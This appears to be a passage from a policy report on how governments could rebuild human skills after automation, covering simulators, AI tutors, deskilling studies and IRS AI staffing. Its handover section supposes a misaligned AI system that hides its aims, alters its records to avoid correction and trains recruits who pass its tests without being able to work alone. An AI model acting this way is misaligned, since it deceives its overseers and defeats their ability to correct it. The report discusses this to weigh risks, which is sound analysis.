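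IRS revenue agents in the late 1980s spent only about 20 of their 113 weeks of training in the classroom, and the rest on real audits. An AI tutor that taught the classroom material in half the time would have shortened the training by about ten weeks, or 9 per cent.

Simulators have a clearer advantage for rare events. An instructor can spend an afternoon staging an emergency that a controller might otherwise not meet for years. In the 1980s the US Air Force built Sherlock, a simulator for technicians who diagnosed faults in aircraft electronics. *A Digital Tutor for Accelerating Technical Expertise* (Fletcher and Casebeer, 2014) reports that 20 to 25 hours on Sherlock improved technicians' work on difficult, rare faults about as much as four years on the job. This is plausible because four years of ordinary work probably include few such faults.

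### Tower simulators

In 1994 Chicago's O'Hare airport began using a simulated view from its tower to train controllers for outbound ground control, the position that directs departing aircraft along the taxiways. In *Evaluation of an Out-of-the-Window Air Traffic Control Tower Simulation for Controller Training*, Nadler (1996) studied the first ten trainees. They certified in 25 per cent fewer days than earlier trainees but needed only 5 per cent fewer hours of training in the tower, so the simulator replaced very little live training. Nadler attributed the saving in days to trainees having learned to work faster in the simulator, which let them handle busier traffic and train for more hours each day.

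The comparison is weak because no trainees at O'Hare went without the simulator during the same period. The simulator was also crude, with three screens and no arriving aircraft, so a modern one might do better.

The difference between days and hours matters because instructors are scarce. With the calibrated values, the formula gave 6.6 years for the FAA to regain its 13,200 certified controllers. If each trainee had needed 25 per cent less time and 25 per cent less of an instructor's attention, recovery would have taken 4.8 years. If the instructor's attention had fallen by only 5 per cent, as at O'Hare, it would have taken 5.9 years. This is only an illustration, because it applies a result from one position at one tower to the whole country.

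The FAA's main evidence today is a 2021 study of its tower simulators. According to the FAA, new hires completed training 27 per cent faster and previously certified controllers 21 per cent faster. NATCA (2025) attributes the study to the consultancy EY. It also expects similar benefits from radar simulators at smaller facilities, an inference from the tower results. Neither figure shows how many hours of live training the simulators replaced or whether more trainees qualified.

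A new hire at a quiet tower takes about two years to certify, so a 27 per cent reduction would save more than six months. But Alegre (2025), reporting for Fox News from the FAA's academy, writes that the agency claims a saving of "weeks". The smaller figure may apply only to the academy's own simulators.

The FAA's 2026 workforce plan says tower simulators at 117 facilities will reduce certification times, and FAA's *Tower Simulation System (TSS)* gives the expected reduction as almost 30 per cent. The FAA has not yet reported results from the expansion, though it has had time to collect some. It was already sending simulators to 19 locations in 2008, according to General Aviation News' *FAA adds simulators to controller training* (2008). Tower simulators also don't help train controllers at the regional centres, who work by radar and take the longest to train.

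### Simulators as extra training capacity

Simulators may help more by increasing the number of people an institution can train at once. In 2015 the FAA needed to train 978 new controllers for its regional centres, but its academy had room for only 738. It built a new simulation lab to increase capacity, according to the FAA's *Academy's new En Route Air Traffic Simulation Lab is up and running* (2015). Moving lessons into simulators also lets the FAA use more retired controllers as teachers.

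Conventional simulators need many staff to play the pilots and the controllers of neighbouring airspace, so trainees can practise only when those people are available. *ASTRA* (2026) describes a simulator that replaces them with speech recognition and automated replies, and scores the trainee's radio messages for accuracy, brevity and completeness. In *AirTrafficGen*, Gould, De Ath and colleagues (2025) used language models to write realistic traffic scenarios, which instructors otherwise design by hand. Both tools could save instructors' time, but neither has yet been shown to help trainees certify sooner.

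Some of the apparent savings may come from teaching part of the job before trainees are hired. Shenandoah University in Virginia has bought a simulator with AI speech recognition for a new two-year certificate. Its graduates will be able to skip the FAA academy, but not the training at their first facility, according to Halldale's *New Certificate Lets Students Skip FAA Academy*. This will shorten the time from hiring to proficiency and relieve the academy, but it won't make the job quicker to learn.

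By 2026 the FAA had found ways to cut months from instruction, but training still took years, according to Scripps News.

### AI tutors for surgeons

Researchers have also compared AI tutors with human experts in surgery, another safety-critical job. Hanna, Gad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, could combine results from only four studies, with 268 participants. AI-taught participants scored 0.20 points higher on a seven-point scale of technical skill. Hanna and colleagues had little confidence in this result, which depended mainly on one study with a high risk of bias, and concluded that it did not support replacing human instructors.

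The trainees in these studies practised on simulators. *Artificial intelligence–enhanced microsurgical training*, a review of 13 studies, found that most tested people in a single session and that there was little strong clinical evidence of better performance in real operations. The results therefore give no figure for hours saved in the operating theatre, earlier certification or a higher training yield.

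### The US Navy's Digital Tutor

The most impressive result for an automated tutor predates today's chatbots. In 2005 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began developing a Digital Tutor to train the Navy's information technology (IT) technicians from scratch. The developers auditioned recognised experts on one-to-one teaching, chose 24, and copied their methods into software. The tutor set problems on real Navy systems, tracked what the learner did and asked for explanations. It never gave the correct answer or a direct hint. Human mentors stepped in occasionally, which Fletcher and Casebeer call essential to the course. The project cost $35.5 million.

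In 2012 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the US government, compared graduates of the tutor with classroom graduates and experienced technicians. Each group of 12 worked in teams of three to fix faults for two and a half days, and Navy experts scored their solutions.

| Group | Training or experience | Problems attempted | Problems solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
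| Tutor graduates | 16 weeks | 140 | 104 | 74% |
| Experienced technicians | 9.1 years on average | 101 | 52 | 51% |
| Classroom graduates | 35 weeks | 87 | 33 | 38% |

The tutor graduates also solved 60 per cent of the hardest problems they attempted, while the other groups solved none.

These differences are large, but the comparison may have favoured the tutor. The problems came from requests for help that ships had sent ashore, so the experienced technicians faced the kind of faults that their colleagues had already failed to fix. IDA had also tested earlier versions of the tutor, so the developers could have learned what the assessors looked for. Casebeer had managed programmes at DARPA, which paid for the tutor, though IDA carried out the assessment independently.

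Part of the benefit may have come from one-on-one teaching. Human tutors had taught an earlier version of the course, and their students scored 143 on the shared parts of a knowledge test, compared with 157 for the software's students. The difference was not statistically significant.

The Navy then used the tutor in a 27-week course that replaced 37 weeks of conventional training, a smaller saving than in the trial. It planned to teach 800 sailors this way over three years. A separate 18-week version trained veterans for civilian jobs, and 97 of the 100 who started finished it. That completion rate is hard to compare with others because the organisers had screened a much larger pool of applicants.

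A workshop held by IDA and the National Academies in October 2017 concluded that digital tutors were ready for "wider and more routine use", which suggests they were not yet in routine use. Ramachandran et al. (2018) describe a later Navy tutor for IT support staff that was meant to complement classroom training.

IT faults may be unusually well suited to this kind of teaching because software can follow every step a technician takes and check whether the system works afterwards. It is much harder to check automatically whether an auditor has found all the income hidden in a chain of partnerships.

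### Learning with AI and working without it

A modern chatbot can explain a subject, but it can also do the learner's work. Researchers therefore distinguish between aided performance, when the learner has the AI, and unaided performance, after the learner loses access to it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that AI help lowered unaided performance, while *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that AI help raised it. The table compares their results with those of three other randomised trials. The figures for Bastani and colleagues come from *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), and those for Shen and Tamkin and for Barcaui come from *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026).

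| Trial | Who was learning what | AI group and control | Aided result | Unaided result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues (2025) | About 1,000 high-school students, mathematics | Unrestricted GPT-4; no AI | 48% better in practice | 17% worse in the exam |
| Barcaui (2025) | 120 undergraduates, coursework | Unrestricted chatbot; traditional study | – | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
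| Shen and Tamkin (2026) | Software engineers, a new programming library | AI assistant; no AI | No significant time saved | 17% lower in a quiz |
| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | 305 adults, fractions | GPT-5 supplied with the answers; no AI | More problems solved | 57% solved, against 74% |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 adults, fractions | Same; control group could see earlier solutions | More problems solved | 71% solved, against 77% |
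| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates, a technical topic | AI allowed, mainly ChatGPT; no AI | Essays 0.34 standard deviations better | Tests 0.28 standard deviations higher at once, 0.21 a week later |

The two 2026 studies differ in ways that could explain their opposite results. Contractor and Reyes told students to learn a topic and paid them partly by performance. Liu and colleagues paid participants the same regardless of how many fractions they solved, and gave the AI the answers in advance. Their participants practiced for only 10 to 15 minutes, so those experiments show a quick effect on effort and performance, not what months of training would do. The gain Contractor and Reyes found a week later was uncertain and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

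How people used the AI seems to matter more than whether they had it. In the second fractions experiment, participants who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of problems on their own, compared with 76 per cent for those who asked for hints and 77 per cent for the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with.

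Experiments that randomly assigned learners to different ways of using the same tool provide better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six, and in four of them, learners steered towards asking for explanations or doing their own work scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. In Bastani's trial, a version of GPT-4 that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions largely removed the harm. But *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions that learners who used this version did no better than those who had no AI.

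Two studies of purpose-built AI tutors were more encouraging. Kestin and colleagues found that physics undergraduates learned more at first from an AI tutor than from active-learning classes. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the teaching company Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils taught mathematics by AI, with human tutors checking every message, did at least as well as those taught by human tutors alone.

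The results for working adults are mixed. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that less educated participants kept a modest part of their AI-assisted gain on a task immediately after the AI was removed. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not junior ones. If that pattern is common, AI may help existing experts improve more than it helps an institution train new ones.

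A trainee's work done with AI can therefore be a poor guide to what the trainee has learned. An agency might reasonably let its staff use AI every day, but a test taken with AI shows only what the person and the system can do together. If the agency wants someone who can take over when the system fails, it has to test that person without AI.

No trial seems to have followed people taught by an AI tutor to full certification in a public job. The Digital Tutor trial came closest because it tested graduates on realistic work, but the tutor was not a generative AI system and the testing lasted only a week.

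### Who checks the AI teacher

The best AI tutors depended on people who already knew the work. The Digital Tutor's developers modelled it on 24 experts, and nine Navy specialists ran the final assessment. In the British schools trial, human tutors approved 76 per cent of the AI's messages with little or no editing, but the rest needed more substantial changes, and a beginner could not have known which ones those were.

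A tutor can also improve the skills it teaches while making others worse. *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* describes a neurosurgery tutor that gave medical students feedback on four measures of performance. Researchers examined 270 other measures and found that the training had improved some and worsened others. They could tell which changes were improvements because they had benchmarks from expert surgeons.

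Such benchmarks could outlast the experts who provided them, but they cover only what somebody chose to record, so trainees could meet every standard and still lack tacit knowledge that nobody measured. The benchmarks also go out of date when the equipment or rules change.

Fluent language makes poor judgement harder to notice. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models as controllers in simulated conversations. Giving them an example transcript made eight of them sound more like a human controller, but did not improve their scores from an automated judge. Newer models may make better decisions, but a trainee who learned from a system with this weakness might give wrong instructions in standard controller phrasing.

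An institution with no practitioners left could judge an AI tutor by how well its graduates do their jobs. This works when results are quick and clear, as with repairing a computer network. It works badly for tax audits, where nobody knows how much tax an agent missed, and for nuclear weapons, which the United States no longer tests. In air traffic control, a serious mistake would reveal poor training too late.

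A second AI system could check the first, but the two might make the same errors, especially if they were trained on the same records. Practitioners from another country would provide a more independent check, if any were available and their work was similar enough.

An institution can check an AI tutor most easily while it still has its own experts. They can correct the tutor's lessons, record how they handle difficult cases and write an exam that the tutor's developers never see.

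## If AI runs a public function and no trained people remain

Suppose an AI system has run a country's tax audits, benefit decisions or air traffic control for 30 years. The agency gradually lost its human staff and did not replace them. The government now wants people to resume the work because the system has failed or officials no longer trust it. If an AI tutor trains the new staff, the agency's own experts would be the best people to check it, but they may have retired long before.

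None of the seven cases went this far. Cambodia came closest, but it had a few dozen surviving doctors, hundreds of half-trained medical students and a neighbour that could lend it teachers. An agency that had relied on AI for a generation would lack most of what helped the others recover:

- Instructors: the FAA still had at least 3,400 fully certified controllers after the 1981 strike. Here, nobody working at the agency would ever have done the job.
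- Former staff: a person who qualified at 25 in the last year of recruitment would be 55, and most former colleagues would be older. West Germany's dismissed judges had been away for only a few years.
- Schools: colleges tend to close courses that no longer lead to jobs, as many American universities did with nuclear engineering.
- Procedures: the old manuals would describe laws and equipment that had since changed. The AI system would not have needed forms, screens or checklists that a person could use, so the agency might not have any.

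Recruits would at least have plenty of real work to practise on, which Barrow's shipbuilders lacked. The agency might also borrow teachers from abroad, unless other countries had handed the same job to AI.

### From 50 teachers to a staff of 10,000

Suppose the government finds 50 people who can teach the job, perhaps retired staff and foreign practitioners, and wants a workforce of 10,000. Training takes three years, each certified worker trains two recruits at a time, and half of the recruits qualify, so each worker adds one new certified worker every three years. If five per cent of certified workers leave each year, the growth formula gives a workforce of 10,000 after about 26 years.

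The table changes one or two conditions at a time.

| Condition | Years to reach the target |
|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 26 |
| Three-quarters of recruits qualify | 19 |
| Four recruits per certified worker | 15 |
| 500 teachers at the start | 15 |
| A target of 1,000 staff | 15 |
| Training takes 18 months | 12 |
| Four recruits per worker and 18 months of training | 7 |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Training time matters most, because halving it more than halves the recovery time. Finding ten times as many teachers saves only about as much time as doubling the number of recruits each teacher trains.

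The starting assumptions may be too optimistic. The rate of one new worker for each existing one roughly fits the FAA's first four years after the strike. At the FAA's later rate of about 0.3, reaching 10,000 would take more than a century. The 50 teachers might also be old. If they all retired after the first three-year course, the total would rise to about 29 years even at the one-for-one rate.

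Growth would also be hard to see at first. After 12 years of paying for training, a government would have a service of only about 600 people and might well give up.

### Whether AI could help people take over

The best argument against this long estimate is that the AI system could help replace itself. It could keep a full record of every case, teach the recruits and run the service until they were ready. That would free certified workers to train more people, and each recruit might learn faster. The government could also simplify the service so that it needed fewer staff. With four recruits per worker, 18 months of training and a target of 1,000, the formula gives about four years instead of 26.

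How much this helps depends on what is wrong with the system. A faulty system makes mistakes that serve no aim, while a misaligned one pursues aims its operators did not intend. For example, if developers rewarded an AI tax system for collecting money, it might have learned to pursue people who would pay a demand rather than appeal against it. If it was capable enough, it might also hide this to avoid being corrected.

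Records from a faulty system would still be very useful. Recruits could study millions of real cases, including those where a court or later audit had proved the system wrong. But the records might not explain the decisions, and they could pass on the fault. If the system had wrongly rejected one kind of benefit claim for years, recruits who learned from its files would probably reject such claims too. A misaligned system could also have left out or altered whatever revealed its aims. The government would then need records outside the system's control, such as court judgments, bank data or aircraft tracks.

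Using the AI system to teach new staff raises a similar problem. A faulty system could still teach the parts of the job it did well, if somebody knew which parts those were. A misaligned system might train people who passed every test it set but could not run the service without it.

If the system's faults were limited, the government could keep it running during the handover while people took over the cases it handled badly. If it had stopped working altogether, the government could provide only the service that 50 people could manage. If the system were misaligned, a long handover would be dangerous because the system would control the service for years, along with much of what recruits saw of the work. The government might then have to choose between a service it could not trust and hardly any service at all.

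Simplifying the service is the most dependable of these remedies because it does not require anyone to trust the AI. A government could replace a benefit that depends on income with a flat payment, or limit flights as the FAA did in 1981. Flat payments would give money to people who do not need it, and fewer flights would hurt passengers and airlines. Simplifying a service may also be harder after AI has run it for decades, because nobody will have had to keep the rules simple enough for people to apply.

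A government could replace the AI system with another one without training 10,000 people. If the original system was only faulty, this would probably be the quickest solution, and most governments would presumably try it first. They would still need people who could test the replacement, and Britain's Ministry of Defence had too few people who could do that kind of testing when it ordered the Astute submarines.

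If the first system was misaligned, the replacement might share its aims, especially if the same company built both or trained the replacement on the first system's decisions. A system from an independent developer would be safer. Investigators could focus on cases where the two systems disagreed, but they would need to understand the work well enough to decide which was right. A few hundred experts might be enough for that, which is a much easier target than 10,000.

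### How skills fade under automation

An agency could lose much of its skill while still employing its trained people. If AI does most of the work and people supervise it, they may get too little practice to take over. Most of the direct evidence comes from medicine and aviation, and the results conflict.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Polish study of 19 doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. The doctors had begun to use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of cases before they began using the AI and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall.

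Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such loss in Norway when they followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
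|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their figure was higher afterwards, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, so it does not show that they had learned from the AI. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

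For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a growth to a 12 per cent rise. The fall in odds in the Polish study works out at about 27 per cent, just outside that range, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth. Each Norwegian doctor did between 69 and 312 examinations with AI, too few to show what many years of use would do.

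Studies of pilots cover longer periods of automation. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach to a runway by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience. Long service would therefore be a poor guide to whether a supervisor could still do the job. The study compared pilots with more and less practice, so it cannot separate the effect of automation from that of flying less often.

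Thinking skills may fade faster than manual ones. Stephen Casner of NASA led a study of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*. The pilots could still read their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practised, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, cites 1970s research that found much the same pattern after pilots took a break from flying. However, the 30 airline pilots in Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010) performed below the American standard for an airline pilot's certificate when they flew five basic manoeuvres without automation.

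Tax audits, benefit decisions and air traffic control are almost entirely mental work. If the pattern in Casner's small study applies generally, people who supervised AI in these jobs could lose the more important skills first.

Supervisors may also have to take over in an emergency. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected after a speed sensor gave faulty readings, and the crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* treats the crash as an example of skill lost to automation. But the passage it quotes from the accident report lists a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude as a contributing cause, so the crew may never have had the skill they needed.

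People who still have their skills can also fail to notice that an AI system is wrong. In studies that Sánchez reviewed, people read medical images much less accurately when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI. Hospitals had adopted a system to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and routine use had not revealed how poorly it performed. It scored 0.63 in an outside test, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

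### The IRS's loss of AI specialists

An AI-run function needs people who understand the system and people who understand the work. The IRS lost many of both in 2025. That May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that an "AI boom" would make up for at least some of the staff cuts, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says*.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, compared with 10 in August 2022. The actual growth was smaller, because 43 of the 126 had begun before the first count but the agency listed them only later. Most of the 126 uses were still in development. In tax enforcement, AI usually provides a risk score or recommendation and an official decides how to act, so the IRS is still far from being run by AI.

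Between January and May 2025, the IRS's research unit lost 63 people who worked on AI at least part of the time, about a tenth of its staff. The team that oversees the use of AI lost more than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors. The chief technology officer's AI team lost half, and the agency paused or suspended its support for 10 of the team's 11 projects. Some of the specialists were probationary employees whom the IRS dismissed and later rehired, but many who returned had to do other work.

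The IRS told GAO that it still planned to use more AI. The agency had not worked out which skills this would require or how to replace those it had lost, and a hiring freeze prevented it from recruiting data scientists. The IRS agreed to GAO's recommendation to identify its skills gaps and write a plan.

Losing auditors can also make the AI worse. Models that choose returns for audit are trained on the results of earlier audits, so fewer audits mean less data. IRS officials feared they would not have enough data to retrain the models when tax law changed. One official said the agency might never deploy a model that ranks returns for audit because it might not have the staff to do the audits.

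The IRS is also using AI to translate old computer code, including a central system written in a 60-year-old language. It expects this to save years and reduce its need for people who know such languages. But if the new code contains a subtle mistake, the agency may have fewer people who can compare it with the original.

The new technology was not ready to cover for the missing staff. In an internal report from December 2025, the IRS warned that critical systems would not be ready when the 2026 filing season opened, according to a separate GAO review of the season. In the same report, the IRS said it expected the units that process returns and help taxpayers to start the season with too few staff or too little training.

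### Regular practice without automation

The simplest way to preserve a skill is to make people use it. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand in simulators and, when feasible, on ordinary flights. The advice is not binding. Some airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever they can.

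Practice has risks, so EASA tells airlines to consider the weather, the traffic and the crew's workload first. As a result, pilots practise mainly in easy conditions. Simulators can provide harder conditions, but without real fatigue or much real surprise.

Many pilots get less practice than they want. According to AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency*, only 36 per cent of pilots in a 2019 International Air Transport Association survey said their airline supported manual flying without restrictions. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some pilots avoid flying by hand because monitoring software might flag their small deviations. It also describes a survey of just over 20 airlines, 30 per cent of which admitted they knew little about how well their pilots could fly manually. An agency that wanted its staff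 to practise would therefore have to protect them from blame for slightly worse results and test them regularly.

The public is also worse off when staff work without AI to stay in practice. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. Doctors working without it might miss growths in up to 14 more of every 100 patients. The harm may be much smaller with experienced doctors, since AI made no significant difference to those in Norway. In a tax office, working without AI would mean slower audits and some missed tax, which is easier to accept.

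### The US Navy's return to celestial navigation

The US Navy has already tried to bring back celestial navigation, a skill that technology had replaced. Celestial navigators work out a ship's position by measuring the height of the sun and stars with a sextant. According to Yachting's *U.S. Navy celestial navigation*, the Navy ended all training in the subject in 2006, when it relied on GPS, and restored it for ships' navigators in 2011.

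The Naval Academy, which trains future officers, followed in 2015 by reinstating celestial navigation. Laursen (2015), in *U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant*, gives the risk of cyber-attack as the reason and quotes an Academy instructor who said of the computers, "there's no backup". Laursen says the Academy's courses ended in 1998, while the Navy says 2006. Both may be right, because some lessons continued for a few years after the main course ended, according to Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015).

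The new instruction in celestial navigation lasted three hours and covered only theory. Ocean Navigator, a sailing magazine, objected that it left out the core of the navigator's work. HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* quotes an estimate that learning to use a sextant could take a year of classes. Even a skilled navigator may be off by several miles, whereas GPS is accurate to within yards.

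Three hours take up very little of the Academy's time, and officers at least learn that another method exists. But an official list of subjects would show celestial navigation as restored, although the students could not yet navigate by the stars. The Navy also had an easier task than a tax agency would have, because it had stopped teaching celestial navigation for only a few years, it was recovering one technique instead of a whole profession, and private sailors had kept using sextants.

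### A paid core of practitioners

A government could instead keep a small group of people who do the job full-time without AI. RAND's proposal for a core of 200 submarine designers is the closest precedent.

By the formula, an agency that kept 500 practitioners could reach 10,000 staff in about 15 years, compared with 26 years if it had to start by finding 50. In 2005 RAND allowed £75,000 a year for each of its designers, and at that rate 500 people would cost £37.5 million a year. They would be much more useful as inspectors than as a reserve. If they decided a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers, they would stay in practice and the agency could compare their decisions with the system's. They could also test a replacement system or correct an AI tutor.

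The core would have to keep recruiting. If 5 per cent left each year and half of the recruits qualified, it would need about 50 recruits a year, which might be enough to keep one college course open. Its members would need to handle difficult cases as well as routine ones, and somebody would have to check that they were not secretly using AI. The arrangement suits tax and benefits better than air traffic control, where two controllers cannot handle the same aircraft independently. In air traffic control, the core might instead run a whole sector of airspace on certain shifts, with fewer flights if necessary.

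A core of auditors or controllers would look more wasteful each year that the AI system worked well. This would make the group an easy target for budget cuts, as practice at the Fogbank pilot plant was.
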